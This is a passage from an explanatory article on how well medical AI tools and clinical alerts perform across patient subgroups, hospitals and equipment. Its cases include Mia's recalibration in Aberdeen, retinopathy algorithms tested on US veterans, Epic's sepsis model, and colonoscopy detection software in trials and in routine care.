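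Topol also describes the effect as "consistent in direction and magnitude across all subgroups", but the trial could have missed large differences between subgroups. The subgroup chart published by Lin and colleagues covers only the roughly 1,400 flagged patients, divided by baseline characteristics, and they describe the analysis as exploratory in the caption. If half of these patients were women, the difference between the effects on women and men would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The alert might prevent 11 deaths per 100 flagged men and 3 per 100 flagged women, and the results could still look consistent. For a group that made up a tenth of flagged patients, an estimate of 7 fewer deaths per 100 would have a confidence interval from about 20 fewer to 6 more.

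The consistent results make it unlikely that the alert greatly helps one large group of flagged patients and badly harms another, but they can't rule out harm in a small group. They also don't cover patients whom the software wrongly scored as low risk. If it underestimated the danger for some ethnic group, for instance, many of that group's sickest members would be missing from the chart.

The trial's most dramatic figure needs similar care because it rests on few deaths. Among flagged patients, 0.2% in the AI group died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% in the control group. That is one or two deaths against about 16, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56. Another randomised trial gives further reason for caution about ECG alerts in general. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*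 tested software for detecting a weakly pumping heart and reported no difference in deaths, either overall or among the patients the AI rated as high risk.

### A kidney alert that may have caused deaths

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert that popped up each time a clinician opened the record of a patient whose blood test had shown a sudden decline in kidney function. The alert applied a fixed rule and involved no machine learning, but like an AI warning, it could affect patients only by changing what clinicians did. An ethics board let the researchers enrol patients without consent because the risk seemed minimal.

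The trial covered 6,030 patients in six US hospitals, and on average the alert made no apparent difference to their outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the control group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. In each group, 8.9% of patients died.

In the two hospitals that did not train doctors, however, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). In the four teaching hospitals, 213 of 2,680 died with alerts and 232 of 2,585 without, a fall of 1.0 percentage points. The non-teaching hospitals had 13% of the patients, so the sum is

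T = 0.13 × 7.0 − 0.87 × 1.0 ≈ 0

An apparent harm and an apparent benefit had cancelled out almost exactly. The fall in deaths in the teaching hospitals could easily be chance, but the rise in the others, with a p-value of 0.003, is harder to dismiss. The control group's death rate in those hospitals, 8.6%, was the same as the hospitals' rate two years before the trial, so the control group had not simply been lucky. When Wilson and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients in the two groups, the relative risk of death fell from 1.82 to 1.58, but its confidence interval still excluded 1.

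There are also good reasons to doubt this result. Wilson and colleagues had planned to examine each hospital separately, but they chose to split them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the data. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways. The p-value for the difference in deaths between the two types was 0.001, and multiplying it by 31 as a crude correction gives about 0.03. That is still low, but the correction ignores the other outcomes and characteristics they examined. They also looked for possible causes, such as extra intravenous fluid, medication or too many other alerts, but found none that explained the deaths. They call the result "hypothesis generating" and think it is premature to blame the lack of teaching.

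Other trials don't settle the matter. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites a 2015 trial of kidney alerts that found more dialysis among patients on surgical wards. Wilson and colleagues found similar effects in medical and surgical patients, so the earlier finding did not recur in the same form. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no association between alerts and lower mortality, though they found less worsening of kidney injury.

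The routine checks in the 2021 trial would have missed the problem. The prespecified analyses by age, sex, race, ward and kidney function showed much the same effect in every group. An independent safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but nobody broke those analyses down by hospital. If the harm was real, it depended on where patients were treated, so analyses by patient characteristics could not have revealed it.

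### Groups nobody thought to record

Investigators can calculate T_g only for groups they can identify. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of the data in which a model may do much worse than its overall score suggests. In its best example, software for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the software's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. When the team labelled the images by whether a drain was present, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

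Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the score mostly reflected easy cases. The software was also least useful in these cases, because doctors had already found and treated the problem. Breaking the results down by age, sex or ethnicity would not have revealed the software's weakness on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list and label the important variants of a disease in advance, but this works only for variants they think of. Labeling hip fractures this way showed that a model that detected 98% of fractures overall detected only 90% of subtle ones. A radiologist can instead review the model's errors for a pattern, as with the drains, but may not spot one. A program can also cluster similar images and report the clusters with high error rates. A simple version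 of this method split the chest X-rays into a cluster in which 17% of cases had drains and one in which 84% did, but on bone and joint X-rays it failed to separate the groups that experts had identified.

Clustering methods have since improved. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They then used an algorithm to group the test images by the model's predictions and by visual features extracted by a separate, general-purpose image model. Sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, race, weight and type of X-ray view, but from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups the algorithm found. In the group with the lowest sensitivity, which was disproportionately heavy men, the model missed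 nine out of ten enlarged hearts.

Part of that wider range results from the method. Because the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, it could put images that the model classified as positive into one group. One such group had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, roughly what selecting only patients flagged by the model would produce. The group of heavy men is a more useful finding, though its sensitivity of 10% has a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Nothing in the records explained some of the groups. Two groups with similar records differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

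A group without a description is of limited use to a hospital, but Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a specialist could still review its members. They also retrained the model using one of the groups, in which pacemakers were common. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain is tentative.

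Clustering may be weakest at finding failures caused by equipment. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that developers train neural networks to ignore irrelevant variation, including differences in how a machine took the image. Groups built from the features such a network has learned may therefore miss the effects of a scanner that degrades performance unnoticed. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses how to find groups when patient or scanner records are missing.

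These methods measure accuracy, but they could also help researchers analyse outcome trials. If a trial keeps the images taken before anyone acted on the AI's output, researchers can later sort patients in both arms into newly discovered groups and compare outcomes between the arms within each group. Randomisation still makes that comparison fair. The groups would usually be small and chosen after the fact, so the results would mainly help researchers decide what to test in the next trial.

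Comparing recorded groups can also mislead, because a difference between them may reflect another factor. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined abnormalities missed by mammography software. Once the analysis allowed for overlap between groups, the misses were associated with architectural distortion, a subtle pulling of the breast tissue that can indicate cancer, but not significantly with race or breast density. A hospital that checked only race and density could have missed the software's main weakness.

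### When the measurement itself is biased

Everything so far assumes that the outcome means the same thing in every group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a case where it did not. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future health costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

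The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, according to Sánchez, so sample size was not the main obstacle to detecting the bias. The algorithm would still have passed the usual subgroup test because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, it predicted costs equally well for both groups. An outcome trial with spending as its endpoint could also have missed the bias, because a programme that concentrates on expensive patients may well save money. The bias appears only when someone compares the scores with a measure of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

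Measuring instruments can have a similar problem. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, are less accurate on darker skin and tend to read too high, so a dangerous lack of oxygen can look normal. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, which summarises a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and others, says the first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make oximeters safe for all skin tones by recommending laboratory tests. A 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described in Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood. In January 2025 the agency proposed new testing recommendations in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical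 Purposes*, citing concerns about skin pigmentation among its reasons.

Including some people with darker skin in a test isn't enough if the results are then pooled. Suppose an oximeter has a typical error of 2 percentage points in 85% of volunteers and 4 points in the other 15%. A common summary, the root-mean-square error, squares the errors before averaging them:

√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 4²) = 2.4

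If the limit were 3 points, the device would pass comfortably, although its error in the smaller group was well above the limit.

Medical AI can inherit this bias. Both models in Adu Bonsu's study, for example, take the oximeter reading as one of 15 inputs. If a trial used the same oximeters to count episodes of low oxygen, it would miss some episodes in patients with darker skin, in both groups of the trial. Recruiting more of these patients would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

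### The case for testing groups on stored data

A developer can reasonably reply that stored data can show whether an AI works in a small group, at much lower cost than a trial of 220,000 people. If a mammography system detects about 80% of cancers, measuring its sensitivity in one ethnic group to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 mammograms from women in that group who had cancer. Hospitals can pool these from many years of records, and researchers can run several systems on the same images. A trial can't select cases this way because it has to enrol people before anyone knows who has cancer.

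This is a strong argument for doing such tests routinely, but few developers seem to publish the results. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 4% of FDA-authorised AI devices came with information on race or ethnicity. If an AI misses twice as many cancers in one group as in another, a hospital should know that before using it, whatever the average result in the trial.

Good accuracy in a group is weaker evidence, because it doesn't establish that T_g is good. For example, the kidney alert applied the standard definition of kidney injury to blood test results, so a test on stored records would have shown it detecting almost every eligible case in all six hospitals. But the apparent harm came after the alert had correctly identified the patient, at a stage that stored records can't show.

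Groups can also differ in how much a correct result helps them or a wrong one harms them. An early cancer diagnosis helps women less if they then wait months for treatment, and a false alarm is more dangerous for a frail patient who may not tolerate an invasive test. To estimate T_g from the AI's accuracy in a group, a hospital would also have to know how its clinicians respond to the AI in that group and how much those responses change patients' outcomes.

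## AI systems that passed validation and failed on new equipment or patients

Suppose a trial were large enough to give a reliable effect for every group of patients. A hospital that took no part in it could then estimate its own average effect by weighting each group's result by that group's share of its own patients:

T_new = q₁T₁ + q₂T₂ + q₃T₃ + …

Here q_g is the share of the new hospital's patients who belong to group g, and each T_g comes from the trial.

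The same sum works for other averages, such as recall rates, and Kelly and colleagues supply real numbers for it. About 14% of the women in their study of Google's mammography software were attending their first screening. Human readers recall more of these women because they have no earlier images to compare. The first reader recalled 11.8% of them and the software only 7.1%. At later screenings the software recalled more women than the reader, about 6.4% against 4.5%. Over the whole study, the difference between software and reader was therefore

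0.14 × (−4.7) + 0.86 × 1.9 = +1.0 percentage points

In a younger screening programme, where half the women were attending for the first time, it would be

0.5 × (−4.7) + 0.5 × 1.9 = −1.4 percentage points

So the same software would recall more women than a human reader in one programme and fewer in the other.

This method has two requirements. The groups must capture every characteristic that changes the result. If first-time attenders in the new programme are also younger or have denser breasts than those in the study, −4.7 may be the wrong figure for them. The software must also give the same output for the same patient. A woman's breasts don't change when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, but her image does, and the software has only the image to work from. A hospital could treat the machine as one more characteristic, but if the trial had no images from that machine, there is no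 T_g to reweight. (Clinicians must respond to the output in the same way too, which is a separate problem.)

### Mia in Aberdeen

Mia is a mammography program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, a London company. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 275,900 screening examinations from seven sites in England and Hungary. The researchers simulated a service in which Mia replaced the second human reader, then compared the results with the human readers' original decisions. The simulated service was non-inferior on every measure at every site, including cancer detection and recall rate, using a relative margin of 10%. The images came from four manufacturers' machines, whereas most earlier studies had covered one or two.

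The study measured accuracy on stored data, and it was less informative about new equipment than its size suggests. Each English centre supplied images from a different manufacturer, so the result for Hologic machines came from Leeds alone. If Mia flagged a woman whom both human readers had cleared, the simulation counted her as cleared, so these flags could not raise the recall total, however many there were. They would have affected only Mia's own specificity and the share of cases going to arbitration, which rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

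Researchers in Aberdeen then ran Mia on stored mammograms from the local NHS screening service, which had examined 55,916 eligible women between 2016 and 2019. All five of the service's machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia's earlier calibration had included an older Hologic model, but not this one. At the threshold the company had set in advance, Mia flagged 48.3% of the women in the test set for recall (21,929 of 45,444). The service had recalled 5.0% of the women it screened.

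Nobody acted on these recommendations, and human arbitrators would have rejected most of them. But Mia's recommendation would have differed from the first reader's for at least 43% of women, and Sharma and colleagues allow for arbitration taking up to four times as long as an ordinary reading. At that upper limit, the Aberdeen service would have spent about 1.7 times as long on arbitration as it saved on second readings.

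#### The scanner upgrade

The company used about 16,000 local examinations to choose a new threshold. Even with that threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped partway through the study, from 8–13% to 24–39%. Mia had not changed, but the image files showed that the jump on each machine coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

There is good evidence that the upgrade caused the jump. Four machines received it at different times, and each machine's recall rate rose after its own upgrade. A change in the women attending would not have followed that schedule. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range, so any change the upgrade made to the images did not disrupt human reading.

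The company then set separate thresholds for images taken before and after the upgrade, with these results in the test set:

| | Women flagged | Share of women | Cancers flagged, of 303 found by screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, recalibrated | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 |

After recalibration, Mia raised about 16,000 fewer flags but detected 21 fewer cancers. It still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader, though these flags included 47 of 138 cancers that had surfaced between screening rounds. In the University of Aberdeen's *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the radiologist Gerald Lip describes Mia as "too sensitive" at first and much better after adjustment. A colleague says the technology is not quite "plug and play".

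A local test on 100 recent Aberdeen mammograms would have caught the bad threshold, even if nobody knew which women had cancer. At the English sites, Mia had flagged 10 or 11% of healthy women. At that rate, it would rarely flag more than 17 mammograms in a sample of 100, but it would have flagged about 48 of those from Aberdeen.

Because the upgrade came later, catching its effect would have required a different test. A hospital could process the same raw images with the old and new scanner software and compare Mia's scores, which would be a stress test in the strict sense. Otherwise it has to monitor the flag rate on each machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that a screening programme buys one version of an AI system, calibrated for particular hardware, and that both the version and the hardware change during the contract.

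#### GEMINI, after the adjustment

In 2023 the Aberdeen service used Mia on new patients in a study named GEMINI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 10,889 women. Each woman had the usual human readings. If the readers cleared her but Mia flagged her, senior readers looked again with Mia's marks visible. In 1,345 of these extra reviews, they recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers.

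Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the 11 extra cancers were a gain of 10.4%. With so few extra cancers, the true gain could plausibly be between about 5% and 19%. This is still stronger evidence than the earlier simulation, because routine reading had already cleared all 11 women. De Vries and colleagues also estimated, again by simulation, that Mia could cut human readings by 19% to 31%, depending on how many people review each extra case. Three-year figures for interval cancers were not yet available.

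GEMINI shows that Mia can be useful once it has been calibrated to local mammography machines. It doesn't show that the calibration holds after an upgrade, because the service paused all changes to its machines during the study, having learned that they could affect Mia's results. Even so, the calibration wasn't perfect. Mia flagged 14.6% of women at a setting that had flagged 13.0% on the older images. The company had recommended recalibrating before the study, but there wasn't time.

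An old coding error did more damage. It ended computer sessions after 30 minutes without activity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those attending, never reached Mia. Tests on stored images could not have found this error because they use images that have already been collected.

### Google's software in London

Google's system had also done well on stored data, but in its silent run at 12 London sites it flagged far more women than the human readers did. The cause is harder to identify than in Aberdeen because several things had changed. The thresholds were based on data from 2016, and by the time of the run in late 2023 and early 2024, services had introduced newer machines, the human readers had become more specific, and the mix of cases was different.

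In the stored data, the software had a 10.9% recall rate on the newer Hologic model, the same one as in Aberdeen. This was a warning, but the newer model accounted for only 4,692 of the stored examinations, too few to have much effect on the overall result. If the London services had moved entirely to that model, reweighting by machine would have predicted a 10.9% recall rate, close to the 11.3% and 12.3% observed. Some of that agreement may be luck, given the other changes, but subgroup testing by scanner model had correctly indicated a higher recall rate.

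Resetting the thresholds met the target at only one of the two services. Kelly and colleagues wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. After the reset, the first reader's rate was 4.7% at both services, while the software's was 6.7% at one and 10% at the other. Recall rates varied considerably from week to week, so two weeks of data were an unreliable basis for a new threshold.

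They also had to use the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. Excess flags become obvious within days, but missed cancers take much longer to measure. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five points requires 150 to 200 cancers. At the pace of the live run, finding that many would take four or five months of screening at both services.

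It would be unfair to blame the product alone for this failure. In a companion study of the same software, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set the threshold using 10,000 cases from each centre and said it would do the same before any NHS deployment. The London run shows why the age of those cases matters.

### What a new threshold can repair

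Recalibration works when new equipment changes the scores but keeps them in the same order. Suppose the AI gives an image from the old scanner a score of s, and would give an image of the same breast from the new scanner a score of f(s). If f(s) always rises with s, the women keep the same ranking, and replacing the old threshold t with f(t) restores every decision. The AUC is also unchanged, since it depends only on the ranking.

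If some cancers score lower on the new scanner than healthy breasts they used to outrank, no threshold can restore the old performance. A hospital can still choose which errors to accept, but they will be more numerous or more serious than before. If the hospital uses a mix of machines, each may need its own threshold.

The stable AUC in London suggests that Google's problem was mostly repairable. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme with Siemens, GE and Philips machines. With the same threshold for all machines, sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on the Philips ones. An executive at the company that makes ProFound said the program was trained mostly on images from Siemens,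 GE and Hologic machines.

Here the scores had shifted downwards. The program flagged 5% of the Philips mammograms and more than 22% of the others. This is more dangerous than what happened in Aberdeen, where the software made extra work that everyone would have noticed. A busy service might welcome a machine whose mammograms the AI rarely flags, and so overlook the problem.

Separate thresholds raised sensitivity on the Philips machines only to 77.1%, and Blum and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to stop using AI on some devices. The evidence for this is thin, because only 35 women with cancer had been imaged on the Philips machines, and the new thresholds raised the number flagged from 23 to 27. Specificity was 92.0% on the Philips machines, higher than on the others, so an even lower threshold might have found more cancers without too many false positives. When Blum and colleagues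 averaged sensitivity and specificity, the Philips machines were only two or three points behind. A larger test on Philips images, before any hospital used the software with them, would have shown whether the software was worse at ranking those images or the threshold was just badly set.

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on outside data. For nearly a quarter, the AUC fell by at least 0.10. The paper's own review found only six eligible studies, with a typical fall in AUC of about 0.03.

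One of those six involved new patients as well as a new site. A program for finding neck fractures on CT scans had about the same sensitivity when researchers tried it on older trauma patients (86%, compared with 85% before), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The study had a high risk of bias because of how it selected patients. If the result is right, a subgroup test by age could have revealed the problem before anyone used the program at another hospital.

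### Seven retinopathy systems and 23,724 veterans

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms designed to detect it, using 311,604 eye photographs from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere. Against the original human grades, their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%.

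Lee and colleagues followed the veterans' health service in referring patients with any retinopathy, and they also counted a photograph as positive if it was too poor to grade. By their figures, 46% of the positive visits had ungradable photographs, 39% involved mild retinopathy, and only 15% involved anything worse. The figures above therefore do not mean that the software missed up to half of all serious eye disease. An algorithm that passed a blurred photograph as healthy was also counted as missing a case. That is a fault, because the patient goes home wrongly reassured, but it differs from overlooking visible damage.

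The algorithms differed sharply in how well they detected more serious disease. Specialists regraded the images from 735 visits. The veterans' own graders had caught every gradable case of moderate or worse retinopathy, and three of the algorithms did about as well. Another, labelled A, missed 26% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. The published percentage and p-value correspond to 11 missed cases out of 43. The sample is small, but an error rate that high could cause people to lose their sight.

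Photography was one of the main differences between the two cities. Atlanta routinely dilated patients' pupils, trained its technicians extensively and retook bad photographs, and 2.5% of its visits were ungradable. Seattle did not routinely dilate pupils, and 16.2% of its visits were ungradable. A stress test that reran each algorithm on deliberately blurred photographs or photographs taken through undilated pupils would have shown how it handled images like Seattle's.

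Some of the gap between the cities arises because a larger share of Seattle's visits were positive, 30% compared with about 15% in Atlanta. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who really had nothing to refer, was 91% to 98% in Atlanta and 78% to 91% in Seattle. An algorithm with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both cities would have a negative predictive value of 96% in Atlanta and 90% in Seattle. Hospitals often care most about this figure, but it depends on the mix of patients as well as on the software.

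#### Comparison with the earlier trial

One of the seven algorithms had authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration, and it must have been Eyenuk's EyeArt. Lee and colleagues promised the companies anonymity and labelled the algorithms A to G, but the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* names the five companies that took part. Only two retinopathy systems, EyeArt and IDx-DR, had US authorisation at the time, and the maker of IDx-DR was not among the five.

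EyeArt had passed a prospective accuracy trial with 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* reports that an earlier version scored about 91% on both measures across more than 100,000 consecutive visits.

Nobody outside the study can tell which letter was EyeArt, so no individual algorithm's results can be attributed to it. But the highest sensitivity of any algorithm on the full set of veterans' images was 86%, so EyeArt's must have been at least ten percentage points below its trial figure. This gap can't simply be attributed to new patients or cameras, because the task also changed. The trial tested EyeArt on detecting retinopathy that was more than mild, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic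 Retinopathy*, whereas the veterans' study also counted mild disease and unreadable photographs. EyeArt may have been one of the three algorithms that matched human graders on moderate or worse disease.

Selection may also have made the products as a group look better than they are. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies but only five completed the study, and companies that expected to do badly had good reason to decline.

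Results were better in a more recent comparison of named products. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight, including a later version of EyeArt, on about 1.2 million images from a London screening programme. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and every product had a sensitivity of at least 95.8% for proliferative retinopathy. This was an easier test than Seattle's, because the London programme dilates patients' pupils and did not count mild retinopathy alone as a reason for referral.

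The products differed much more in their false alarm rates. Among people with no retinopathy, the least specific product flagged 61.4% and the most specific flagged 4.3%. A single product's rate could differ by as much as 44 percentage points between groups of patients. Sensitivity for serious disease was largely consistent across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, so their errors were mostly false alarms rather than missed serious disease. But a clinic with a different mix of patients could face a very different workload.

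### None of these systems had first passed an outcome trial

Mia and Google's software had passed tests on stored images, and EyeArt had passed a prospective accuracy trial. None of the three is known to have improved patients' outcomes in a randomised trial before the results described here. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most evidence on retinopathy AI concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than patients' outcomes. These cases therefore show that good accuracy in one place doesn't guarantee it in another, but they don't directly refute the claim that a good outcome trial is enough.

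Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without a randomised trial showing that it helped patients. In a study published in 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Unlike Mia, it ranked patients poorly, so changing the alert threshold could only have traded missed cases for false alarms. Any hospital could have discovered this before adopting the model by running it on its own patients without showing staff the alerts.

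An outcome trial probably would not have protected Aberdeen. The scanner upgrade altered Mia's scores before any reader saw them. A trial at hospitals running the old scanner software would have measured the effect of the scores Mia produced with that software, however large or long the trial was.

A defender of trials could plausibly argue that Mia's false alarms might have done patients little harm. Human arbitrators reviewed the cases it flagged and, if they could keep up, would have cleared most of the women it flagged wrongly. The upgrade would then have affected the readers' workload more than anyone's health, and T might have stayed much the same. The argument is less plausible for the Swiss program, which failed to flag cancers on images from Philips machines. If a service had used it to replace a reader, nothing would have prompted anyone to look again at the cancers it missed.

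A cleaner test of the defender's claim would need a system that succeeded in randomised trials on patients and was then used in a new setting. AI for colonoscopy comes closer than any of these cases, because many randomised trials preceded its routine use. However, the main endpoint in those trials was a surrogate, and the users may have changed more than the equipment did.

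## Colonoscopy AI: strong trials and weak results in routine care

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera into the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps while drawing the camera back out. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them during the examination. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it.

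Trials usually judge this software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. This is a respectable surrogate endpoint because patients of endoscopists with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But those endoscopists may also be more careful in general, such as when washing the bowel and looking behind its folds, and software that draws a box on the screen doesn't necessarily make anyone more careful. The rate also counts one tiny adenoma the same as several large ones. *Evolution of colorectal cancer screening technologies and health economic evaluation* describes a Polish screening programme in which higher detection was significantly associated with fewer cancers only among endoscopists whose rate had started below 26%.

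### The gain in randomised trials

Few medical AI systems have as much randomised evidence as colonoscopy AI. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials covering 36,201 cases. Endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. (The published counts for the AI group, 7,098 of 16,253, give 43.7% instead.) The pooled relative increase in detection was 21%, with a confidence interval from 15% to 28%.

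The gain was smaller for advanced growths, which are already cancerous or the most likely to become so. Endoscopists found at least one advanced growth in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without it, and the average number per colonoscopy hardly differed. With AI, they also removed almost two extra harmless polyps in every ten colonoscopies.

### Stanford's three months with the device

Doctors at Stanford University tested one of these products, Medtronic's GI Genius, in ordinary practice (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023, *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*). The hospital used it in its largest outpatient endoscopy unit from February to May 2022. The endoscopists received the standard training, could switch the device on or off, and were not told what the researchers expected to find. They used it in 97% of eligible colonoscopies.

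The main analysis covered 619 screening and follow-up colonoscopies by 24 endoscopists. Ladabaum and colleagues compared these with 619 that the same endoscopists had done before the device arrived. Since detection might have changed anyway, they also measured the change at five other Stanford units without the device. This design is called difference-in-difference:

effect = (after − before, with the device) − (after − before, at the other units)

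The adenoma detection rate fell from 41.8% before the device to 40.1% with it. The odds ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.56. The odds are the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of not finding one, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI. The ratio can exceed 1 despite the fall because it also reflects the trend at the other units and differences between patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the unit did not keep the device.

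The Stanford study was too small to establish that its results differed from those of the trials, although Ladabaum and colleagues write that they "contrast sharply". *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a later analysis of 48 trials, put the relative gain in detection from GI Genius at 15%. At Stanford, that gain would have raised detection from 41.8% to about 48%, an odds ratio of roughly 1.29, which is well inside the study's confidence interval. Because its estimate was so imprecise, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

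### Other studies in everyday practice

*Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia* combined non-randomised studies and, like Stanford, found no improvement in detection. It covered eight studies with 9,782 patients, according to MDedge. However, the results varied a lot between studies, and the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Without randomisation, the patients examined with AI may have had more or fewer adenomas than those examined without it.

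Some randomised trials also found no benefit from AI. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* analysed 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada and found detection rates of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without. The margin of error on that difference is more than eight percentage points either way. A much larger trial enrolled 3,213 people who had tested positive for hidden blood in their stool. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* reports that endoscopists found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients with AI and 34.6% without, and that adenoma detection didn't differ either. This trial is much firmer evidence of no gain, at least among patients whose test results had already given endoscopists good reason to expect growths.

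By contrast, the British trial COLO-DETECT found that GI Genius increased adenoma detection in routine practice. It randomly assigned 2,032 people to colonoscopy with or without the device. *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius* (Seager, Sharp and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 1.56 adenomas per procedure with the device and 1.21 without. Medtronic funded the trial and the endoscopists knew when the device was on, but the gain was large and the confidence interval clearly excluded zero.

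The largest study of routine use also found a gain. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at the US Veterans Health Administration, which gave GI Genius to 42 randomly chosen facilities and used 97 others as controls. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference-in-difference of 4.9 percentage points. The odds ratio was 1.22, and its confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.28 lies entirely within Stanford's much wider one.

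The relative gain in adenoma detection among the veterans was about 10%, compared with 15% in trials of the same device. The study measured the effect of having the device available, so some of the shortfall may come from endoscopists who left it switched off. About three quarters of the endoscopists who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Routine use of GI Genius therefore probably increases adenoma detection, but by less than the trials suggested, and some hospitals may gain little or nothing.

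### Why ordinary users might gain less

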